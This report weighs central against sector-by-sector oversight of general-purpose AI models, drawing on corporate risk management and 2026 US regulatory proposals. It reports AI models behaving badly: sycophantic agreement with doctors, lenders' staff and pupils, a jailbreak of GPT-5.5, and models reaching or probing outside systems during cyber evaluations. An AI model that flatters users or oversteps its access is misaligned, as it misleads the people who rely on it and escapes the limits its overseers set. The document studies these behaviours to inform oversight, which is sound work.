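# Central or sector-by-sector oversight of general-purpose AI models

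## General-purpose models and the bodies that could oversee them

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many tasks and that companies can build into products in many fields. The same model may summarise patient records in a hospital, assess loan applications for a lender and tutor pupils in a school. Most governments divide the oversight of such work among sector regulators, each responsible for one field, such as medicines, banking or road safety, whatever technology people use there. The alternative is a central body, a single authority that judges AI risk across all sectors. Companies that build or use the models face a similar choice between one risk committee for the whole firm and separate arrangements in each business unit.

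### From developer to deployer

Most older AI systems did one job. To build a credit-scoring system, engineers collected past loans with known outcomes and trained the system to predict the outcome for new applicants. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) explain in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that training a general-purpose model starts differently. The developer, meaning the company that trains the model, hides words in enormous quantities of text and has the model fill in the blanks. This training isn't aimed at any particular job, but it produces an internal representation of language that is useful for a great many. Under the definition in the EU's AI Act, which calls the developer a "provider", a general-purpose model must be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks".

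According to a recital of the Act in *AI Act Documents*, a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. Developers offer their models as downloads or through a connection over which other software sends requests. A product builder often trains the model further on examples from one field (fine-tuning), then adds an interface and sells the result. The deployer is the organisation that uses the product in its own work, such as a hospital, lender or school. The legal definition, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, excludes people who use AI for personal purposes.

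*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a legal study with funding from Microsoft, finds that "no single actor in the chain has a complete picture". It describes developers who know their models' weaknesses but not what customers will do with them. Product builders adapt the model to the settings where harm occurs, though they are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer. Deployers understand their own use best but may never hear of a fault that the developer found long before. Commercial secrecy explains some of these gaps, but even full disclosure by every firm would miss some risks, because they arise only when the pieces are combined.

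The supply chain also runs from a few large developers to a very large number of organisations. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 large model providers and used public documents to trace who supplies, funds or works with whom. Their filtered map contains 4,520 organisations, with Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic the most central. Google's supplies, which include more than models, reach 1,019 organisations within two steps. Some links are easy to overlook. For example, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has used OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft. The map is densest around the big developers because the search began with them, and it omits private deals. Even so, it shows how a fault at one developer could reach organisations that have never dealt with that developer.

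### The model and its uses

Model-level oversight covers how a developer trained a model, what the model can do and how it generally behaves. Whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon is a model-level question, because the answer depends little on which customer bought it. Use-level oversight concerns a particular use and setting, such as whether a lender's product turns down applicants unfairly. Use-level questions multiply quickly because different uses carry different risks. Wang and colleagues point out that the same model can produce unsuitable material when writing children's stories, invent facts or leak client secrets when drafting legal documents, and introduce security holes when writing software.

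A central body or a sector regulator could oversee either general-purpose models or their uses, although many people assign models to the central body and uses to sector regulators. For example, a central body could rule on individual medical products, and a banking regulator could require test results on a model from every lender that relies on it.

The word "centralised" needs the same care, because it covers four choices that a government or a company can make separately.

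| Choice | Done by a central body | Done by sector regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Who gathers information | Hospitals, lenders and schools report faults to one office | Each reports to its own regulator |
| Who sets standards | One test and one pass mark apply to the model everywhere | Each regulator writes its own test and pass mark |
| Who decides in a given case | One authority rules on whether a tutoring product may stay on sale | The education authority rules on it |
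| Who enforces | One authority fines firms or orders a developer to withdraw an update | Each regulator acts against firms in its own field |

A country could collect every fault report in one office and leave all the decisions to the sectors, or it could write one standard centrally and let sector regulators apply it. Any such mixture is divided oversight, and the EU has adopted a version of it. The four choices also have very different drawbacks. Sending copies of fault reports to a central office takes no power from a health regulator, whereas moving case decisions there gives judgements about patients to officials who may never have worked in a hospital. An argument for centralising reports therefore doesn't support centralising decisions, although people on both sides of the debate often treat centralisation as a single proposal to accept or reject.

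### How companies handle the same problem

Large companies faced this problem long before AI, and for years most of them left each department to manage its own risks. *Does Enterprise Risk Management Increase Firm Value?* (McShane, Nair and Rustambekov, 2010) describes how corporate risk managers usually handled insurable risks, such as property damage and legal liability, while the treasury department used financial contracts to protect against changes in interest rates and exchange rates. Nobody was responsible for examining how the two sets of risks might interact.

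Enterprise risk management (ERM) means managing all of a company's risks together. McShane and colleagues give the example of an insurer that sells both life insurance and annuities, which pay customers an income until they die. If customers die sooner than expected, the insurer loses on the life policies and gains on the annuities. The two risks partly cancel, so if each department bought its own protection, the company would pay for cover it does not need. With AI, the concern is mostly that risks which look small and unrelated in each sector share a source and occur together, so that they add up instead of cancelling. In both cases, units that look only at their own risks miss how those risks are connected.

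Enterprise risk management (ERM) usually comes with a central risk function, whose staff monitor risk across the whole company and do not report to the units they monitor. A chief risk officer normally leads it. Researchers have often treated the appointment of a chief risk officer as the sign that a company has adopted ERM. Their findings on whether ERM makes companies more valuable are mixed.

Companies commonly describe the division of labour in risk management as "three lines of defence". The first line consists of the units that deliver a product or service and own its risks. The second line, which includes enterprise risk management (ERM), helps and challenges them. The third line, internal audit, is independent of management and tells the board whether the other two are doing their work. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA, 2020) revised the scheme and renamed it the Three Lines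 Model.

The IIA's *The Three Lines Model* allows a chief risk officer to report directly to the board, which gives the officer some independence from the rest of management. But once second-line staff set risk limits and policy, they are not independent of that work, and someone else has to review it. The same would hold for a central AI body that both wrote the standards and judged whether they worked. The first-line unit also remains responsible for managing its risk, even when there is a second line.

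A company with very different business units is a useful comparison for AI oversight because it faces a similar problem. If a firm makes medical scanners and also lends money, each unit has specialists who understand its risks, and someone at the top has to judge the whole firm while knowing less about each unit than they do. The business units correspond to sectors, their risk specialists to sector regulators, and the central risk function to a central AI body. Companies have tried both central and unit-by-unit oversight for decades and publish accounts, which gives researchers something to measure. Central AI regulators have no comparable history. A bank that runs one model in lending, customer service and fraud detection faces the AI oversight question directly, and its board has to decide whether to oversee the model centrally or unit by unit.

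The comparison has two limits, the first of which is ownership. A company may have thousands of shareholders, but in effect it has one owner, on whose behalf a single board can order a unit to stop. The IIA notes that stakeholders' interests can diverge, and the board's job includes ranking them. A society has no such owner or board. Patients, borrowers and parents want different things, and sector regulators hold powers under separate laws, which a central body cannot set aside merely because it disagrees.

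The other is that a company has a common measure of loss. McShane and colleagues could judge risk management by a single number: the market value of a company's shares plus the book value of its liabilities, divided by the book value of its assets. No such number covers a missed cancer, an unfair refusal of credit and a pupil who leaves school misunderstanding evolution. Wang and colleagues find "no shared regulatory objective" across the uses of these models, and add that experts in different fields tolerate different amounts of risk and even use different vocabulary. A chief risk officer can usually compare two dangers by converting both to money, but a central body that ranks harm to patients against harm to borrowers is making a political choice.

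### One update in three sectors

Suppose the hospital, the lender and the school all use products that run on one model, and the developer releases an update that makes the model agree too readily with users. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy.

Something similar happened in April 2025. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update did well in standard pre-release tests and in a trial with a small number of users, though some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. Its account covers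 only ChatGPT, but research from 2026 suggests that it is realistic to extend the case to the hospital, the lender and the school.

In the hospital, a doctor who suspects the wrong illness receives a summary of the records that supports the suspicion. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested a related task, diagnosis, on 61 published cases with 21 configurations of eight models. They first asked each model for its own list of possible diagnoses, then showed it notes from a clinician who had missed the right one. After seeing the notes, the models listed the correct diagnosis less often, by 5.4 percentage points on average and by 29.8 points for GPT-4o. Notes from an expert raised the figure by 20.4 points, partly because the models repeated what the expert had written.

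This would make the fault hard for a health regulator to spot. Where doctors are skilled, a more agreeable model looks like a better one. Errors would be concentrated where doctors are inexperienced or tired, and the regulator could reasonably conclude that some hospitals had a problem with supervision.

A financial regulator would instead see loan files in which the model's assessment keeps matching the loan officer's first impression. The closest study, *The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026), concerns questions about company accounts, not loans, and comes from staff at Writer, a firm that sells AI to businesses. It found that telling a model it was wrong usually reduced its accuracy only modestly, while giving it background information about the user's preferences reduced accuracy far more. When that information favoured a wrong answer, the accuracy of GPT-5.2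 on one set of questions fell from 87% to 49%, and about three quarters of its wrong answers didn't mention the preference. An inspector reading such loan files would find tidy reasoning with no sign that the loan officer's view had influenced the model, and might well suspect the staff of bias.

The school may receive no complaints, since pupils tend to like a tutor who tells them they are right. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) built a test from 360 misconceptions in six subjects. A scripted pupil presses the tutor to agree by misusing advanced jargon, citing class notes or pleading not to be told they are wrong. GPT-5.2 gave way more often to appeals to authority and feelings, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to jargon. They stress that agreeing with a misconception can be unsafe in a lesson even when the answer is neither toxic nor dangerous by the usual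 standards. An education authority might not notice the problem until exam results arrived months later.

Each regulator would have a sensible but incomplete local explanation. A body that received reports from all three fields could notice that the trouble began in the same week, find that the products ran on the same model and ask the developer to withdraw the update. A fault like this, which produces failures in several places at once, is called a common cause. The body could also see that problems too small to alarm any single regulator were large when taken together. For this it would need to know which products run on which model, and the gaps in the map by Cen and colleagues show that this information cannot always be found in public documents.

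It could not expect the same symptoms everywhere, either. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) proposes that the strength of sycophancy depends on how reliable a model is on a given topic compared with how reliable its maker advertises it to be. If that is right, one update could leave the lender's product almost unchanged while badly affecting the school's.

A central body's general tests might also miss the fault. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to sound friendlier and asked them factual questions. The rate of wrong answers rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 points on medical questions, and the friendlier models endorsed users' false beliefs more often. Scores on two standard tests of knowledge and mathematics held up in all but the smallest model.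 So one change in training can do damage across several subjects, as the example assumes, without lowering the usual scores. A central body would have to know in advance to test for agreement with users. It would also need someone who could read a patient's file and tell whether the model had echoed a doctor's mistake or good judgement.

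## The case for one central body

Supporters of a central body usually focus on the model itself, before any hospital, lender or school has bought it. The Center for AI Policy's *Broadening AI Regulation Beyond Use Case* (2024) is an early statement of their case. NVIDIA and IBM had suggested leaving airline AI to airline regulators and medical AI to medical regulators. The Center, a Washington advocacy group, accepted that this "made sense as recently as 5 years ago", when almost every system did one job. But it thought general-purpose models had since brought dangers that no sector regulator could handle: misuse across many fields at once, very fast progress, and systems that escape human control. It wanted a single regulator that would impose stricter requirements on more capable models.

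### Testing the model once

A model acquires most of its abilities in training, and any one product shows only a few of them. A model that summarises patient records may also be able to write working attacks on computer networks, but a health regulator checking the summaries has no reason to look for that. Somebody has to examine the model as a whole, and doing so once costs less than having every sector repeat the work.

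But models change after they are examined. Developers update them, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and product builders train them further. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy make this point in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published in July 2026. Nguyen was chief AI officer at the US National Security Agency, and Tabassi was chief AI advisor at the federal standards institute. They support a central body but raise five design questions about its independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement. On measurement, they warn that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment" and that a certificate issued on one date fails for systems that change afterwards. A central body would therefore have to keep testing, which would be more expensive than testing each model once.

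Few people can properly test frontier models, meaning the most capable models at a given time. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy expect talent to be "the scarcest resource" because private companies increasingly employ the experts. If the regulators for medicines, banking and schools each tried to hire a testing team, they would compete with one another and with the developers, and most would probably end up with a team too small to be useful.

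Pooling the testers also has a drawback, because a staff shortage at a single testing body weakens the check on every frontier model at the same time. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a framework with a mandatory test before release, run by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the rule would be only as effective as CAISI's capacity allowed. The scarcity of testers is a good reason to put them in one office, but they could still pass their results to a health regulator and let it make the decision about a medical product.

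Testers also need access to a model before its release. At present each developer decides which testers to admit, under a non-disclosure agreement and for one release at a time. This sometimes works. Britain's AI Security Institute received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch, found a universal jailbreak (a general way around the model's safeguards) and published the result (Gadinis, 2026, *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*). METR, an independent evaluator, spent a month in spring 2026 with unreleased models at four developers. It is hard to imagine dozens of sector regulators each negotiating such access. A central body with a legal right of access could settle the terms once and share what it found.

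However, a central body would also be a single point of failure. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy expect an organisation with early access to every developer's models to become "one of the world's highest-value espionage targets". They also see a risk that, if officials guard the findings too closely, the body will become an extension of the intelligence agencies without the protections those agencies have. A gap in a single shared test would also affect every sector, whereas if several regulators tested separately, one might notice what the others missed. OpenAI's own testing had this kind of gap when it lacked a release test for sycophancy.

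A central body could hold the right of access to models and let several evaluators use it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for qualified independent evaluators with enough funding and access to frontier models. Using several evaluators makes it less likely that they all miss the same problem, but it also gives more people access to confidential information.

A central body has the clearest advantage in dealing with harms that fall within no sector's remit. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in which a Claude model reached other organisations' systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had broken into or probed US and Australian government websites. These incidents happened while developers were testing their own models. They involved no medical device,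 loan product or tutoring service, so hiring more specialists in each sector would not have closed the gap in oversight.

### A standards body paid for by industry

Events in June 2026 strengthened the practical case for a central body. The US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and OpenAI made significant changes to a model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the moves excessive, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI objected that officials had relied on powers not designed for frontier AI and had given Anthropic no due process. If a permanent body published its tests, developers would at least know what they had to pass.

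Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed such a body on 14 July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He models it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates US brokerage firms. The industry pays for FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

The AI body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", regardless of where it was developed or whether others can download it. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological threats and other high-risk abilities, along with signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Once the process had been shown to work,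 a frontier model would have to pass before release in the US market. Hassabis proposes that the body revise its tests, perhaps every quarter, and eventually write secret ones so that developers could not train their models to pass. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar plan, for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop the plan, and the president's chief of staff was reviewing it. Fortune (2026) noted that no federal agency except the SEC has a law that expressly lets it hand powers to a self-regulatory organisation and supervise how that organisation uses them. By September, Gadinis was saying that the regulator in the Treasury's version would report to a Treasury official.

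The obvious objection is capture, in which the regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare industry funding to bond issuers paying the agencies that rate their bonds, an arrangement that damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA's board must have more public members than industry members, but there are concerns that the public members' own conflicts of interest change over time. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose that only neutral, non-industry funds pay for deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean, while developers could pay for shared testing equipment. This would protect the standard from the influence of the companies' money, but it would do less to limit the influence of their expertise, because under Hassabis's plan the body would initially develop its tests in consultation with the frontier developers.

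The comparison with FINRA has another weakness. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that FINRA rests on nearly a century of federal securities law and enforces statutes as well as industry standards. Without a law from Congress, an AI version would have mostly its own standards to enforce. Ramzanali and Lenhart also cite Better Markets, a financial-reform group that sees little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately, even with the SEC's backing.

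Critics also suspect that the developers want rules that keep competitors out. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, has made this charge, and Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raises the same possibility. Hassabis's exemption for models below the frontier, including those of startups and universities, would reduce this problem but not remove it, because a young company would face the full test just as it became a serious competitor. However, not all the large companies want such a body. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

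Companies can capture sector regulators too, but a frontier body would be unusually exposed. It would oversee only a handful of companies and might depend on them for money, access to models and recruits.

### An agency with the power to say no

Other proposals would give the final decision to the government. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) contrasts Hassabis's plan with that of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wanted a federal agency closer to the Federal Aviation Administration, able to block model releases from its first day. Under Anthropic's June framework (2026), developers would test for "a defined set of catastrophic risks", publish the results and answer to an agency with authority to act on them.

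Amodei's November plan goes further, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). It includes mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and outside evaluators working inside the companies. The government could block training as well as releases, and a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next. A central body could enforce this last rule but no sector regulator could, because the rule covers what a developer does with a model inside its own company, where there may be no deployer to inspect.

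Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four co-sponsors. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill contains the frontier-oversight core of a 269-page draft the two had negotiated earlier. In November, Trahan proposed an Office of AI Security. Senator John Thune, the Republican majority leader, wants an office that can block a release, and Senator Bernie Sanders wants a pause until a new cabinet agency exists.

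The legal scholar Cass Sunstein offers the broadest list of powers. *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) proposes a body of about five members that could investigate companies, require regular reports, write binding rules, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. Courts could review its penalties and rules. The commission might have to report on the dangers of AI within 90 days of its creation. Sunstein leaves open whether it should license AI companies or take its funding from them, and calls the whole list tentative.

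Sunstein would prefer the commission to be independent of the president but doubts that the Constitution now allows it. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided in June 2026, the Supreme Court largely ended the independence of federal agencies, with an exception for the Federal Reserve. Sunstein instead proposes that the president publicly promise not to dismiss members without good cause, though no court could enforce that promise.

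Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, considers presidential control the decisive objection to any federal AI agency. Under each of the plans from Sanders, Thune and the Treasury, final authority rests with an official whom the president can dismiss at will. Trump had just posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, which Gadinis reads as a warning about who would control such an agency.

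The objection also applies to most sector regulators. After *Slaughter*, the president can dismiss their heads too, so moving the work to them would not take it out of presidential control. But that control would be more concentrated with a central body, where replacing one official could change the treatment of every frontier model. A president would have to replace or persuade the heads of several sector regulators to get the same result.

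Gadinis's preferred alternative is also partly central. It is modelled on the history of international accounting standards. Professional bodies set up a committee in 1973, which worked much like a club for 25 years. The SEC then refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 the standard-setting board separated from the industry that paid for it. Its members became full-time, left their firms and took salaries from a foundation they did not control. Today more than 140 jurisdictions require the standards. A similar AI board would write one standard for frontier developers, and auditors would check each developer against it. This would keep the standards out of the control of the president's appointees. But the accounting board became independent only because a public regulator insisted on it, and an AI board would probably need an equally firm regulator behind it.

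Ramzanali and Lenhart want an agency with a much wider remit. They argue that AI depends on markets that Congress never properly regulated, such as data brokers, cloud computing, search engines and app stores. They say laws for a few frontier developers "may be necessary today" but would not address the problems in those markets. In a proposal published on 2 December, they call for an expert agency that would enforce rules on safety testing and transparency, encourage competition and protect personal data.

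| Proposal | What it would cover | What the body could do |
|---|---|---|
| Standards body (Hassabis, July) | Models above benchmark thresholds | Test before release, voluntarily at first; later, keep models that fail off the US market |
| Regulator under the SEC (White House, July, per Claims Journal) | Leading models | Vet safety; its tests, funding and exact powers remained undecided |
| AI Regulatory Commission (Sunstein, September) | AI companies, with no stated limit to the frontier | Investigate, write rules, fine companies and issue emergency orders; perhaps license them |
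| Federal limits (Amodei, November, per AIAIAI.FYI) | Frontier developers | Require assessments and audits, block training or releases, impose a wait between models |
| Expert agency (Ramzanali and Lenhart, December) | AI and neighbouring technology markets | Enforce rules on testing, transparency, competition and data |

### How much the proposals would centralise

Most of these bodies would deal only with frontier models and catastrophic risks. Axios compared three AI leaders and found that all of them wanted to target a small class of very powerful models rather than impose a broad crackdown. These plans would centralize oversight of the models themselves, but few would create a central body that also judges AI risk in hospitals, banks and schools.

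Hassabis does not list sycophancy among the risks to test for, so the model that an update made too agreeable could pass every listed test and still endorse a doctor's mistaken diagnosis. The standards body would not examine the lender's product if it ran on a smaller model. Sunstein's commission could write rules for such cases, but it would need people who understood lending and medicine, and it is unclear from the arguments about scarce testers and early access where it would find them.

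Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy also doubt that people would trust a body with such a narrow scope, measuring only what companies and security agencies fear while ignoring jobs, privacy and inequality. They expect officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an American body funded by industry as the judge of international standards. Widening the scope might win more trust at home, but it would give the body more political choices to make, such as how to weigh lost jobs against better medical care.

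Microsoft has a central system for reviewing uses of AI. According to Gadinis, a committee of senior executives writes the company's AI standard, and an Office of Responsible AI enforces it through staff in every engineering team. A separate review process for sensitive uses has handled over 1,900 cases since 2019, including 450 in the most recent year. It relies on precedent, can refer a case to the chief executive, and once refused to put live facial recognition on police body cameras. So central review of uses is possible, at least when one company selects the difficult cases and has people in each team to bring them forward. A national body would face many more cases and would have no staff inside the organisations it oversees.

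### What the White House did instead

The Trump administration created none of these bodies. According to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, the president ordered a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models in June, and officials finished it by 1 August. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reports that the Commerce Department manages the reviews and has reviewed leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Republican senators blocked attempts in September to fast-track two AI safety bills. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress and reported that Trump still opposed regulation.

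On 29 September Trump and senior figures from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that each developer of frontier models should have. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, and an internal team checks that those controls work. An independent outside auditor also assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure problems are fixed. An executive order the same day told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The accord created no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

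The four layers resemble the three lines of defence in corporate risk management, with an outside auditor added. They centralise oversight inside each company. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but the accord does not assign a public authority to compare what the boards learn. If a company's customers reported problems, its board committee might discover that an update had caused trouble in several sectors. The committee would then have to decide whether to withdraw its own company's product. Kupor and other officials think the accord is stronger than it appears, because audits and reports to a board can have serious consequences under securities law.

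Trump also set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, notes that it has no statutory authority. On 15 October, the task force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days to settle how the government should handle the technology. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that it asked the president's science advisers to assess AI risk in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". None of these is a sector such as lending or education.

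Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). The task force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late notification. The system would centralise some information-gathering but leave standards and decisions where they are. The warnings would come from developers, so a hospital or school that noticed a fault would still have nowhere central to report it.

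The developers have kept asking for more. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* on 2 December that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all called for strict limits on the same day. OpenAI's leaders wanted developers to prove their safety measures before building more capable systems. Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture. In early December the United States still had no central AI regulator, and the task force had until mid-February 2027 to finish its work. Curi reports that Kupor suggested the task force may end up dividing AI regulation among federal agencies.

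## The case for sector regulators

If the task force divides AI regulation among federal agencies, it will return to the position the White House took in March 2026. The White House's *National Policy Framework* (2026), a set of recommendations to Congress, said that Congress "should not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". It favored "existing regulatory bodies with subject matter expertise" and industry-led standards. By July, officials were considering a very different plan, under which a regulator would sit under the SEC.

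Britain made a similar choice and has kept to it. According to The Next Web's *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly*, the government deliberately avoided a dedicated AI law and left oversight to existing regulators, hoping to seem friendlier to innovation than the EU. In both cases, the government wanted light rules as well as expert ones, but someone who wants strict rules can also prefer specialist regulators.

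### What sector regulators already have

Whether an output is harmful often depends on who receives it. A nurse on a poisons helpline may need to know what dose of paracetamol is fatal, but the same answer could be disastrous for a suicidal teenager. A tester who sees only the model's answer can't tell which case it is. A health regulator knows who will use the product and what staff will do with the answer.

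The law also differs between fields. Wang and colleagues point out that courts have spent decades working out when copying a protected work counts as fair use. Governments control biological and nuclear materials on the principle of acting before harm occurs, even on uncertain evidence. A single AI framework for both fields could overlook the "stakeholders and experts best positioned to guide policy decisions".

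Sector regulators already have legal powers, while a new body would have to wait for a legislature to grant them. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how British financial firms treat their customers. Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, writes in *The Mills Review* (2026) that the FCA's authority depends on the activity, regardless of whether the company is "a bank, an insurer, a technology firm or even a dentist". The FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and its Senior Managers Regime makes named executives accountable for their part of the business. If a lender's AI product started echoing the first impressions of its loan officers, the FCA could apply both sets of rules at once.

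Mills received 140 written submissions, and no firm argued for changing how senior managers are held accountable. Ashley Alder, who chairs the FCA, called the reliance on these existing rules critical to keeping pace with AI. *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*, a law firm's summary (Kirk, Toms and colleagues, 2026), describes a five-step scale of how much work people hand over, from AI as a tool to AI that acts while a person monitors. The rules work well on the first three steps, but on the last two it becomes harder to say which manager was responsible or whether anyone had meaningful control.

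Regulators also learn from the firms they supervise. The examples of good and poor practice in the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) come from its supervisory work and from schemes in which it helps firms test AI. According to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026), the examples include checking results across groups of customers and preparing for a service to fail. They add no new requirements, but the FCA holds firms responsible for AI that they buy from others. This gives a lender a reason to ask the developer hard questions before it buys, though a large bank will probably get better answers than a small credit union.

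### From many purposes to poor proxies

Wang and colleagues offer the most careful argument against regulating the model itself. They argue that older AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers, help to make decisions about people and so raise similar concerns about fairness, transparency and accountability. Legislators could therefore write one law for all such systems, as Colorado did in 2024. General-purpose models have no such shared purpose, because they can be used to write a story, draft a contract or approve a loan. The Center for AI Policy concluded from this change in technology that sector regulation had become outdated, while Wang and colleagues conclude that a single law for all AI no longer fits.

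The rest of their argument follows in steps:

1. Because the uses have no shared purpose, regulators have no shared goal.
2. A rule for every use must therefore leave out the details that make each use risky.
3. The only features left in common are technical ones, such as the size of the model or the computing power that went into training it.
4. Regulators fall back on these features as proxies for danger because they are easy to define and measure, although they are often poor guides to harm.

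Rules that target the technology itself are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". A threshold for computing power could catch a harmless climate model and miss a low-compute bot that spreads misinformation. It also goes out of date as developers learn to do more with less computing. Companies can design around such rules, too. When the EU wrote its rules on genetically modified crops for one technique, recombinant DNA, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be at least as risky. Wang and colleagues recommend regulating what people do with AI and what happens as a result, whatever the technology. They don't want to excuse developers, who still control the core of these systems and have great influence over everyone who builds on them.

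It is hard to dispute that a general-purpose model has no single purpose, but the same fault can still appear in many of its uses, as it did when an update made one model too agreeable.

The claim that regulators have no shared goal holds for only some rules. No single pass mark for accuracy would suit both a bedtime story and a hospital discharge letter. But every deployer would benefit if developers had to announce updates and report known faults, and such a rule requires no judgement about what counts as harm in a hospital or a bank. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly calls for governments to weigh costs and benefits carefully before restricting how people may use a model, but finds little downside in asking developers to register large ones. Registration also gives the government much more information about the most advanced models.

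The harm a poor proxy does depends on how it is used. The EU treats models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations as possible sources of "systemic risk" and requires their developers to evaluate them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) accepts this use of computing power as a first filter, but rejects it as a way to decide whether a risk is acceptable. If the climate model crosses the threshold, its makers have some extra work, which is a tolerable mistake. The cheap bot is a bigger problem, because nobody looks at a model that falls below the threshold. Sara Hooker has also questioned whether such thresholds will last. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) discusses this doubt and notes that there was little research on the thresholds even though governments were already using them.

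Replacing computing power with test scores, as Hassabis proposes, wouldn't fully answer Wang and colleagues' objection, because they count scores on tests of ability as proxies too. Still, testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks measures the danger much more directly than counting the operations used to train it.

### Dangers that come with the model

The argument is weakest where the danger comes from what the model can do and hardly depends on the customer. Wang and colleagues accept this and would allow rules based on a model's technical properties if three conditions hold: rules about uses are impractical for the risk in question; the risk is severe, plausible and traceable to the technology; and the benefits of regulating exceed the harm. They give the example of a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, where a penalty after the event would come too late.

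Most of the American proposals for a central body concern dangers of this kind, so the two sides disagree less than they appear to. A frontier agency that tested whether models could help with biological weapons could meet all three conditions. An agency that set accuracy standards for medical summaries would probably fail the first, because health regulators can deal with those summaries directly.

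Under the second condition, Wang and colleagues want evidence that a danger is plausible, but they also note that catastrophes have little or no history from which to estimate their likelihood. Some of the evidence has to come from examining models, which a regulator of banks or schools has no reason to do. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues that until governments can evaluate models well, thresholds for cost and computing "may be the only tenable proxy available". The case for at least some model-level oversight is therefore stronger than Wang and colleagues suggest when they call it a "last resort".

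Specialists would still have plenty to do. Wang and colleagues trace the stages of a biological attack, from harmful intention to idea, genetic data, live organism and release. The later stages require materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Governments can screen orders for biological materials, license researchers and inspect laboratories. The people who do this work know far more about pathogens than a general AI office is likely to.

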